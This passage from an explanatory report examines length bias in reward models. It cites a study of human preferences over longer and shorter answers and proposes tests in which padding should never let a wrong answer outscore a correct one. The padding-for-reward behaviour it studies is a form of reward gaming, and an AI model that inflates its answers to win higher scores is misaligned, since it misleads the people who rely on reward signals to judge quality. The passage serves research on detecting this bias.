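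A more sensible test holds the content fixed and changes only the length, but the right reward gap still isn't necessarily zero. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. A reward model that matched them would score the longer version 0.68 lower. That estimate comes from only about a hundred pairs, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.2. The pairs were also all GPT-4o answers to one-sentence questions, and people asking for a legal explanation or a recipe might have different preferences about length.

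*One Bias After Another* sets the more modest standard that padding alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Developers can test this wherever answers can be checked, without deciding how long an ideal answer is. For open-ended requests, they need evidence from readers. They could write the same answer at 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, ask people with different needs which version they would rather receive, and compare how readers' preferences and the reward model's scores change with length. Readers' preferences would probably peak at different lengths for different prompts, so a single correction for length would be too strong for some and too weak for others.
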